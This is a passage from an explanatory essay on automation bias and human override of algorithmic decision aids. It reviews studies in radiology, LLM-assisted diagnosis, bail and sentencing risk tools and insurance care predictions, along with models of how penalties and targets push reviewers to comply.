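| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28 points |

The last column is derived from the other two. When a suggestion is right, giving the correct rating is the same as following it. A correct rating after a wrong suggestion means the reader rejected it, so inexperienced readers followed the bad advice in at most 80.2 percent of those cases. True selectivity could be higher, because some readers may have rejected a wrong suggestion but chosen another wrong category.

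Even the inexperienced radiologists did not copy every suggestion. They rejected about a fifth of the correct ones, but they may have rejected the wrong ones about as often. Experience helped, though the most experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these readers with radiologists working without the system, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gap came from bad suggestions hurting the readers' performance and how much from good ones helping it.

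A smaller study that Sánchez describes did make that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. These misses are errors of omission. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes and found that they looked less often and for less time at the cancers the AI had failed to mark, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that they need not look there.

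Skilled readers may even lose more by relying on the software. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, cites a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. A reader who can find cancers that the software misses loses that advantage by searching less carefully. Six people are too few to establish this, and it seems to conflict with Dratsch's data, in which experience protected readers. The two findings may both be right, since rejecting a visible suggestion takes a different skill from searching where there is no suggestion.

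### Trials with language models

The systems in those studies gave a rating or marked an image. A language model can also give a doctor a diagnosis with reasons, and several recent trials tested what happens when those reasons are bad.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Because these averages include the three cases with sound advice,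 the errors presumably lowered scores on the other three by about twice as much.

The course did not make these physicians immune, but because every participant had taken it, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may just be how people respond to any adviser who seems competent.

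People can also agree with a wrong machine without deferring to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened in and produced possible diagnoses, which it showed to the doctor in only some of the consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time. Doctors who did not see it still gave that diagnosis 38.8 percent of the time, because hard cases mislead both doctors and software.

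The 17-point difference is a better estimate of deference than the 55.8 percent, though it was not statistically significant. Overall the assistant did more good than harm, raising the share of consultations in which the doctor listed a correct diagnosis, among up to three, from 62.3 to 74.6 percent. One of the study's three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

People can also defer to biased hiring recommendations, which can be hard to recognise as mistakes in any single case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five job applicants to interview. The researchers matched the main candidates' work histories for quality and used names and memberships to signal race. People who saw no recommendations, or balanced ones, chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI favoured one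 group, people favoured that group too, up to 90 percent of the time.

Participants followed the AI whether its bias matched common racial stereotypes or contradicted them, so they were probably not just using it as an excuse to act on prejudices they already had. Some were influenced by the recommendations even though they considered them poor or unimportant. The bias was noticeable in the most extreme conditions, where the AI recommended only white candidates for a job or only non-white ones.

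In the largest of these studies, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the answer is five. Participants could consult an AI chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others.

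In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on about half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent if it was wrong. Their average confidence was 77 percent, compared with 65 percent for people without the chatbot, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 79.8 percent figure overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds, because its wrong answer was the one that many people give anyway. Participants without the chatbot answered only 45.8 percent of questions correctly. Accuracy is a fairer measure of the chatbot's effect. It was 71.0 percent when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong, with both figures including questions on which people chose not to consult it.

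In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they had got it right. Selectivity rose from about 7.5 to 34.5 points. These participants rejected more of the bad advice and followed slightly more of the good advice, so they had not simply become suspicious of the chatbot. Even so, they accepted 58 percent of its wrong answers. Because the same participants got both the money and the feedback, the experiment does not show which helped.

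### Why people accept the answer

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. In Shaw and Nave's combined results, the chatbot's errors had less effect on people who enjoy demanding thought and on those who did better on a short reasoning test. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, concludes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking a diagnosis of a complicated illness takes much the same reasoning as making one, so most of the time the machine was supposed to save is lost. Even easy checks are rare when nothing seems wrong. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 percent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click a link to verify it.

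Fluent explanations may also encourage deference. Before they answer, many language models produce a "chain of thought", text that resembles step-by-step reasoning. This text can improve the answer, but it does not always reflect how the model arrived at it. Lack and colleagues argue that it makes a system look capable of judgement. In their account, people defer only if they also believe that the machine knows better than they do, since most people would not ask just any thinking being to calculate a drug dose.

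That is an argument rather than an experimental result, though Lack and colleagues cite evidence that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random. A good explanation should also make mistakes easier to find. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) makes this case for doctors, who can compare the stated reasons with what they know about the patient. Whether an explanation helps probably depends on whether it points to something the reader can check.

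Anchoring could produce deference even in people who think hard. Requarth describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the number they rolled influenced the sentence. Nobody regards dice as a source of expertise, so neither laziness nor misplaced respect explains the result. In another study Requarth cites, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's views on social issues as they wrote essays, and warning them beforehand made no difference.

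If anchoring matters, people should resist a machine's answer better when they have already committed to their own. Green and Chen's results for participants who estimated first fit this expectation. However, the advantage these participants had was partly due to training. Their estimates had improved even before they saw the model's prediction for a given case, apparently because they had learned from its earlier predictions.

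People may also defer because it is sensible. An adviser that has been right repeatedly is probably right again, and someone with many decisions to make cannot investigate each one fully. On this view, the radiologists in Dratsch's study drew a reasonable conclusion from ten correct suggestions in a row, and the researchers then changed how the system behaved. Effort, fluency and anchoring can contribute to deference alongside rational trust. But rational trust should respond to evidence of failure, which may be why people became more selective when Shaw and Nave told them how they were doing.

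### Why a better machine can have a worse monitor

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* why building more accurate machines can weaken the human check on them. She anticipated the "empty cycle of oversight" that Green and Chen later described. A computer works faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the person checking it cannot follow its work in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge added that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

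Researchers have since developed this into what they call the control problem. The operator of a reliable machine sees few failures and comes to believe that it needs no watching. The operator's attention moves to other work, so when the machine does fail, the operator is less likely to notice and less ready to take over. Studies of pilots, drivers and industrial operators support this account, and the problem affects experts as well as novices. Conversely, people catch more failures when they work with a less reliable system.

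Improving a machine could lead to worse decisions if its users check it less. Suppose a crude aid is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and its wary user catches 8 of the errors, so 2 get through. A better aid is wrong in only 4 cases, but its user has relaxed and catches 1, so 3 get through. A nearly perfect aid that is wrong once in 200 cases would let errors through at a lower rate than either, even if nobody checked it. The danger is greatest between these extremes, when the machine is accurate enough for people to trust it but still makes mistakes that matter.

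Proponents of this argument conclude that high-stakes decisions should not depend on a person monitoring a machine that is merely good. One option is to wait until the machine is much more accurate than a proficient expert. Another is to divide the task so the machine handles only the parts it does almost perfectly and the person has real work to do on the rest. They also see some use for crude tools, because people do not trust them enough to stop thinking.

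A program can far outperform experts and still make many mistakes. It might, for example, detect early signs of a disease 80 percent of the time when doctors can hardly detect them at all. Complacency would do little damage in that case, because even an attentive doctor could not catch most of the program's mistakes. It does more damage where a program is better than people on average but fails on cases that a person would find easy.

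It is also unclear how far the control problem applies to decision aids. Much of the evidence concerns people who watch a system and wait for something to go wrong, whereas a radiologist or a judge has a new case to examine every few minutes. That should hold their attention better, although the eye-tracking study suggests that attention can slip even then. An unreliable aid does not necessarily keep people alert either. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study was wrong about half the time, yet people without feedback followed most of its bad answers, perhaps because they didn't know how unreliable it was. People probably stay vigilant because of the errors they find out about, and many offices never learn which of their decisions were wrong.

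### How much harm does deference do?

These experiments are better evidence that deference happens than of how often it causes harm. The researchers mostly controlled the advice and made it wrong far more often than a usable product would be: in 12 of 40 mammograms, three of six medical cases and about half of the puzzles. Sánchez warns against treating Dratsch's figures as an estimate of what happens in routine screening. No patient's care depended on those readings, and a radiologist might look more carefully when it does.

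The experiments' artificially high error rates could bias the results in either direction. They exaggerate the total damage, because real aids give bad advice less often. But if the control problem is real, a person who sees one error a month may be less prepared for it than a participant who sees one every few minutes. The low stakes could also bias the results either way, because real work brings responsibility but also tiredness and interruptions.

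Large trials in clinics avoid some of these difficulties because they measure the combined effect of an aid's benefits and the harm from deference. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and the reading workload was 44 percent lower. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would include many that the readers had missed, were no more common in the AI group. Some radiologists with AI support may well have overlooked cancers that the software did not flag, but if so, the software's benefits outweighed that harm.

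Even Shaw and Nave's rigged chatbot did not make people less accurate overall. In the first experiment, people who had the chatbot averaged about 51 percent accuracy across the questions it got right and those it got wrong, compared with 46 percent for people who had no chatbot.

Their figures also show why rejecting more advice is not always an improvement. Participants who consulted the chatbot rejected 7.3 percent of its right answers and 20.2 percent of its wrong ones. If they kept those habits with a chatbot that was right 95 percent of the time, they would reject about seven right answers and one wrong one in 100 questions, so they would do better to accept everything. Rejecting advice at these rates does more good than harm only if the chatbot is right less than about 73 percent of the time, even on the generous assumption that everyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the correct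 one. People might become more selective with a different machine, but rejecting wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones does not by itself justify overruling an accurate machine.

All of this supports deferring to an aid with a known good record, but users often have no such record to go on. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when independent researchers evaluated it across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. Staff saw those alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance of working out how bad the model was.

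## Override: how often people refuse the machine, and whether they should

In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail before trial. The judges often refused. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge released only 37 percent of eligible defendants without money bail. Some judges did so for more than 70 percent, and others for almost none. These judges seem to have kept making their own decisions, unlike participants in laboratory experiments, who tend to follow a machine too readily.

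The reform achieved little as a result. If every judge had complied, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out before trial would have risen by 37 points. It rose by four, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. Release without bail rose more at first, by 13 points according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. The two measures can differ because a defendant released without bail might have paid it and gone home anyway.

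Yet the recommendation had a large effect on these same judges. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies Kentucky, where judges already had access to risk predictions before June 2011. The reform added a recommendation to be lenient for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent in the first group relative to the second. Part of that rise came from judges who had not looked at the predictions until the law required it. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off.

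Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors: no earlier convictions, no pending cases and no missed court dates. A judge can see without an algorithm that such a defendant is low-risk. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points in these cases, so the recommendation must have done something other than inform judges. Albright's explanation is that judges were more lenient because whoever designed the recommendation would take some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

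People can therefore overrule an algorithm often and still be strongly influenced by it. A judge might waive bail for 26 percent of low-risk defendants before a reform and 37 percent after it. She still overrules the recommendation to waive bail in most cases, but it has changed her decision for 11 of every 100 low-risk defendants. An override rate, like an agreement rate, is a poor measure of influence.

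### How far a recommendation moves a judge

Researchers can measure a recommendation's effect more directly when it changes at a cut-off score. Virginia adopted a sentencing tool in 2002 to identify the quarter of nonviolent offenders least likely to reoffend, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail to probation or a lighter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who narrowly qualified for a diversion recommendation with those who narrowly missed one. Those with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

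*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Where the algorithm's recommendation switched from release to detention, the share of defendants judges released fell by nearly 14 percentage points.

| Setting | Recommendation | How often judges refused it | Effect on cases near the cut-off |
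|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Release without money bail | 63% (median judge) | 30–40% more lenient decisions, in relative terms |
| Virginia sentencing | Diversion from prison or jail | About 60% (median judge) | 6 points less likely to go to prison or jail |
| Mid-Atlantic bail | Release | 12% | Nearly 14 points more likely to go free |
| Mid-Atlantic bail | Detention | 54% | Nearly 14 points less likely to go free |

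The effects of 6 and 14 points are far smaller than the 72-point influence that the AI agent had on the analysts at Greenfields. The 14 points also include the effect of a worse score, which the judge sees next to the recommendation. The gap is not surprising, because the agent gave arguments to people who mostly had no view yet, on questions with two defensible answers, whereas a judge has usually sentenced hundreds of burglars and already has views about burglary. But it means that the first step of the argument, that decisions come to follow the machine's output, holds only weakly in these courts.

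The fifth step, that the machine settles the choice, has weaker support. One test was whether outcomes still depend heavily on who makes the decision, and in Virginia they clearly did. The strictest judges diverted about 20 percent of the offenders whom the tool rated low-risk, while the most lenient diverted almost 70 percent.

A lack of alternatives to jail and political pressure may explain some of the strictness. Voters are likely to punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but may not notice one who jails a harmless person. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky, which elects its judges, with New Jersey, where governors who championed reform appointed the judges. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after the state introduced risk assessment as part of a broader bail reform.

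### Aversion and appreciation

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on what they called algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs well. Participants had to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. People seem to lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing each make mistakes.

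Four years later Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The same advice moved them further when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The preference was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

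The best attempt to reconcile these findings is *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments on how people interact with machines. It concludes that people accept an algorithm's help with a decision, and often rely on it too much, but dislike giving the decision up entirely. This fits the two sets of experiments fairly well, because Dietvorst's participants had to commit to either the model's forecasts or a person's, while Logg's could give the advice as much weight as they liked.

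Chugunova and Sele also found that people are more willing to involve machines in work that seems analytical than in work that seems social or moral. They describe a field experiment in which a chatbot sold financial services over the phone about as well as experienced salespeople when customers did not know it was a chatbot. When it identified itself at the start of the call, sales fell by almost 80 percent. Customers complained that it lacked knowledge and empathy, though its performance on the calls was no different.

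Algorithm aversion is therefore weaker evidence against the takeover argument than it first appears. People resist algorithms least when a person has the final say, as with a decision aid. In a later experiment, Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. The right to override a machine may make people more comfortable following it, and so make it easier for them to give up actual control over the decision.

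### Refusing bad advice and good advice

The best field evidence against the second step of the argument, that people cannot tell good output from bad, comes from the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County. For a time, a software fault gave some families the wrong risk score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have produced. In 2020 they reported that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Nobody had planted the errors as a test or warned the screeners about them. However, the screeners could compare the score with what the caller had told them.

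Hospital prescribing software shows why override rates are hard to interpret on their own. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts about allergies, doses and drug interactions. If nine in ten alerts concern an interaction that does not matter for the patient, a doctor who overrides 90 percent may be judging every one correctly, while a doctor who has stopped reading them will also override the alerts that matter.

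Doctors do reject some good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five American cardiologists each read 200 heart ultrasounds twice, once alone and once with an AI system's assessment. According to an expert panel, 100 of the scans showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The AI flagged all 100, but the cardiologists still missed about 16 percent of them when they had its assessment. They found 79.4 percent alone and 83.8 percent with the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.073).

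The cardiologists had some reason to be careful, because the AI also flagged 18 of the 50 scans that the experts rated as moderate. Playford and colleagues suggest that experienced cardiologists are slow to change settled habits, but the difference by experience was not significant either, and five readers are far too few to establish it. The AI's maker sponsored the study and employed or paid three of its five authors. Reading times fell by 24 percent, which was the clearest benefit, but some of that may be due to practice, since each cardiologist read the first 100 scans without the AI.

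A much larger experiment shows experts failing in the other direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the student's five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. The proposed mark was too harsh for some teachers, whose student deserved 8, and too lenient for others, whose student deserved 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark, and told the rest that an algorithm had.

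A teacher who left the mark alone would have been 3 points out. Teachers who received the harsh mark ended up 1.39 points out on average if they believed it came from a colleague, and 1.59 if they believed it came from an algorithm. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22 percent. For the lenient mark, the label made no clear difference.

On a scale from −5 to 5, these teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03. Yet they let a harsh mark stand more often when it was attributed to an algorithm than to a colleague, which supports Chugunova and Sele's distinction. Goulas and colleagues think the teachers saw the harsh algorithm as more competent, but they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, which makes this explanation doubtful. The effect of the label was also small compared with the effect of having any proposed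 mark at all, so most of the error that teachers left in the algorithm's marks would have remained if the marks had been attributed to a colleague.

### The arithmetic of an override

People evidently refuse machines, sometimes for good reasons. For yes-or-no decisions, there is a simple way to work out whether these refusals improve the decisions.

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and gets 800 right. A reviewer overrides 100 of its decisions, of which 30 were wrong and 70 were right. The overrides correct 30 errors and introduce 70 new ones, so the number of correct decisions falls to 800 + 30 − 70 = 760.

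More generally, suppose the reviewer overrides k cases, and the machine was wrong in a share w of them. The number of correct decisions changes by

kw − k(1 − w) = k(2w − 1).

Overriding helps only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases that the reviewer overrides (w > 1/2).

The reviewer in this example has some skill. The machine was wrong in 20 percent of all cases but in 30 percent of the ones she overrode. Someone who overrode 100 cases at random would have fixed about 20 errors and spoiled about 80 correct answers, leaving 740 correct decisions. She did better than that by 20 decisions, but the office would have got another 40 right by ignoring her. Her selectivity is also positive, at about 6 points, because she followed 91 percent of the machine's right answers and 85 percent of its wrong ones.

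The reviewer's task gets harder as the machine improves. To break even, she has to find a group of cases in which the machine is wrong two and a half times as often as usual if its overall error rate is 20 percent, and ten times as often if the rate is 5 percent.

The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose instead that leaving a child in danger is nine times as bad as investigating a family unnecessarily. A screener who overrides recommendations to screen out then does more good than harm if more than one in ten of the overridden recommendations were wrong. For overrides of recommendations to investigate, the share must be more than nine in ten. The threshold rises when there are more than two possible answers, as in a diagnosis, because a doctor who rejects the wrong disease may choose another wrong one.

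### Do judges' overrides help?

Courts cannot apply this arithmetic directly. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have fled or committed a crime.

The best-known estimate of what algorithms could achieve in bail decisions comes from a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They simulated a system in which an algorithm chose whom to detain, and found that it could reduce crime by up to 24 percent without increasing the jail population. However, as Stevenson and Doleac point out, most such studies assume that the algorithm replaces the judge, so they do not show what happens when a judge sees its advice and can reject it.

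Angelova and colleagues examined that arrangement. They first separated a judge's skill from her leniency. A judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court or get arrested again, even if she is excellent at distinguishing high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. So they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

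The researchers estimated the missing outcomes using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. They tracked how misconduct changed from stricter judges to more lenient ones to estimate what would have happened if the court had released everyone below a given score. Without this step, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from none to 98 percent of the judges doing worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumed about the detained defendants.

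On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent beat it. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

Counting overrides would not have identified those judges, because they departed from the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, at similar scores and for similar-looking defendants. They had similar experience and politics, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference lay in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants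 after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

This is strong evidence that not every professional with a right to override an algorithm will improve on it. But the city's procedure gave its judges little chance to learn anything useful. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the defendant appeared by video from the jail. A judge who listened to both sides might have better reasons to disagree with a score.

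Other professions show a similar pattern. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. They also cite research on written medical guidelines, which raise the same problem even though no machine is involved. Most of doctors' departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But another study found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not apply.

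### Goals that the score leaves out

An override that looks like a mistake may serve a goal other than predicting reoffending. Virginia's sentencing tool gave young offenders high scores because young people reoffend more often. Judges have long been lenient with young offenders because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and they remained lenient when using the tool. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual rise was 4 percentage points.

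Stevenson and Doleac conclude from these decisions that earlier research probably overestimated how many prediction errors judges make, since decisions like these look like errors if judged only by reoffending. They found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, partly because Virginia's judges chose leniency over acting on one of its most important inputs. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants, and measures of accuracy can't determine whether that tradeoff would have been worthwhile.

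This defence works less well for the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city. They may have had other goals, but the law there required them to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest, not blame or mercy. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results for defendants of different ages and races, for more and less serious charges, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new violent crimes.

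Some goals behind overrides are also hard to defend. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. In the Virginia courts that the tool influenced most, racial disparities in sentencing grew after its introduction, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants whose scores were equally high.

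Self-interest can also affect compliance. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so there is little sign that the judges were using the recommendations better.

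Interviews suggest that judges can also use a score without deferring to it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* describes judges in four large American criminal courts who selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions. They had to process heavy caseloads, protect the public and withstand political scrutiny, and a high score helped them defend a strict decision. In court records, a judge who cites a score to support a decision she has already made looks the same as one who follows it.

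### When a person and a machine do better together

A person and a machine together can in principle outperform either one alone, but experiments suggest that this is uncommon. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, the algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. The assisted people did best in only 16 of the articles.

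Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reached a similar result in 2024 by pooling 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination did beat people working without AI, so the aids were usually worth having. But people often had the better answer on the screen and did not use it. When people were better than the machine at a task, the combination tended to beat both. Presumably someone who knows a task better than the machine is better at recognising when the machine is wrong.

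Averages like these combine good designs with bad ones. Most designers build an algorithm to make the best decision on its own, and then show its answer to a person. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that designers should instead consider how the person will respond. If a manager already judges one kind of applicant well, advice about those applicants can only confirm what she thinks or mislead her. The algorithm will help more by advising her on the applicants she tends to misjudge.

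They tested this idea in an online experiment in which participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from different algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would change their decisions only where they were unsure. Participants who used it made better decisions than either unaided participants or the best algorithm alone. A real employer would find this harder, because it would first have to learn where its managers go wrong, and it never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

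## Pressure to comply: penalties, targets and lack of time

A person can follow a machine while believing it is wrong. A welfare clerk may think the computer has put a claimant in the wrong category but confirm it anyway, because changing it would mean explaining herself to a supervisor. In the office's records, she looks the same as a colleague who trusts the computer. Training her to spot errors would not solve the problem, because she had already noticed the error when she confirmed the category.

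### The price of a failed override

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this kind of pressure. In the model, a decision-maker sees an algorithm's recommendation and then chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as jailing a defendant or releasing him. Society loses something when a harmless defendant goes to jail or a dangerous one goes free. The decision-maker alone feels a further loss, but only when a decision against the recommendation turns out badly.

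A simplified case shows what this does. Suppose that an error normally costs a reviewer 1, but an error made after overriding the machine costs her 1 + k, where k stands for the audit, the reprimand or the newspaper story. Let p be the chance, as she sees it, that the machine is wrong. If she follows the machine, her expected cost is p. If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1 − p)(1 + k), because her override is a mistake whenever the machine was right. She does better to override only if

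p > (1 + k)/(2 + k).

| Extra cost of an error after an override (k) | How likely the machine must be to be wrong before she overrides it |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 50% |
| 1 | More than 67% |
| 3 | More than 80% |
| 8 | More than 90% |

With no penalty, the threshold is one half, which is also the point at which overrides begin to improve a set of yes-or-no decisions. At k = 3, she leaves alone many decisions that she thinks are probably wrong. Suppose she correctly puts the chance of a machine error at 70 percent in each of 100 files. Overriding all of them would leave 30 errors, while following the machine would leave 70. But each of the 30 errors would count 4 against her, for a total of 120, while each of the 70 would count only 1. So she signs, even though she still thinks the machine is probably wrong in each file, and the office makes 40 more errors than if she had overridden it.

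McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the penalty for wrongly departing from a recommendation grows, people follow recommendations more, until they depart from them only when certain. The penalty has the most effect in doubtful cases and none on someone who is sure of the answer, since she runs no risk of incurring it. In some settings, giving a recommendation therefore leads to worse decisions than giving none, which could not happen if people treated the recommendation purely as information. One remedy McLaughlin and Spiess propose is for the algorithm to give no recommendation where it is least certain, so that the reviewer has none to depart from.

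The penalty for a mistake is likely to be lopsided in practice, as it is for judges, who risk more by releasing a defendant than by jailing one. A doctor who skips a recommended test risks a malpractice suit, while one who orders an unnecessary test risks at most a complaint from the insurer. The penalty can also be purely psychological. People tend to feel losses more than gains, so if they judge outcomes against the recommendation, a mistake they could have avoided by following it will hurt more than other mistakes.

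This model fits the bail judges well who became more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before an election. The algorithm was no more accurate at that time, but a release that went wrong would have been more damaging for the judge.

Many workplace pressures penalise a reviewer for overriding the algorithm, whether or not she is right. She may have to fill in a form, persuade a supervisor or miss a target. If each override carries a penalty of f, and an error carries a penalty of 1 whether she overrides or accepts, she does better to override only when she thinks the probability p that the algorithm is wrong is greater than (1 + f)/2. That threshold is 80 percent when f is 0.6. When f is 1 or more, she never gains by overriding, even if she is certain that the algorithm is wrong. A penalty only for mistakes would not deter her in that case.

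### nH Predict and the 1 percent target

Targets can penalize staff for overriding an algorithm. nH Predict, a program owned by naviHealth, projects how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need after an illness or injury. The American health insurer UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by STAT, a health news outlet, which claimed that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected.

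For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee who thought someone needed a 21st day could not keep that patient without missing the target. If it applied to an average, she could keep one patient longer but would soon have to send others home earlier to compensate. Either way, a justified departure from the projection would count as a failure. The target would also discourage stays shorter than projected as well as longer ones, though patients have more reason to fear a stay that ends too early.

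Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs naviHealth, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In a statement in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson called it a guide for informing providers and families about the care a patient may need. Optum says coverage decisions depend on the criteria of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, and on the terms of the member's plan.

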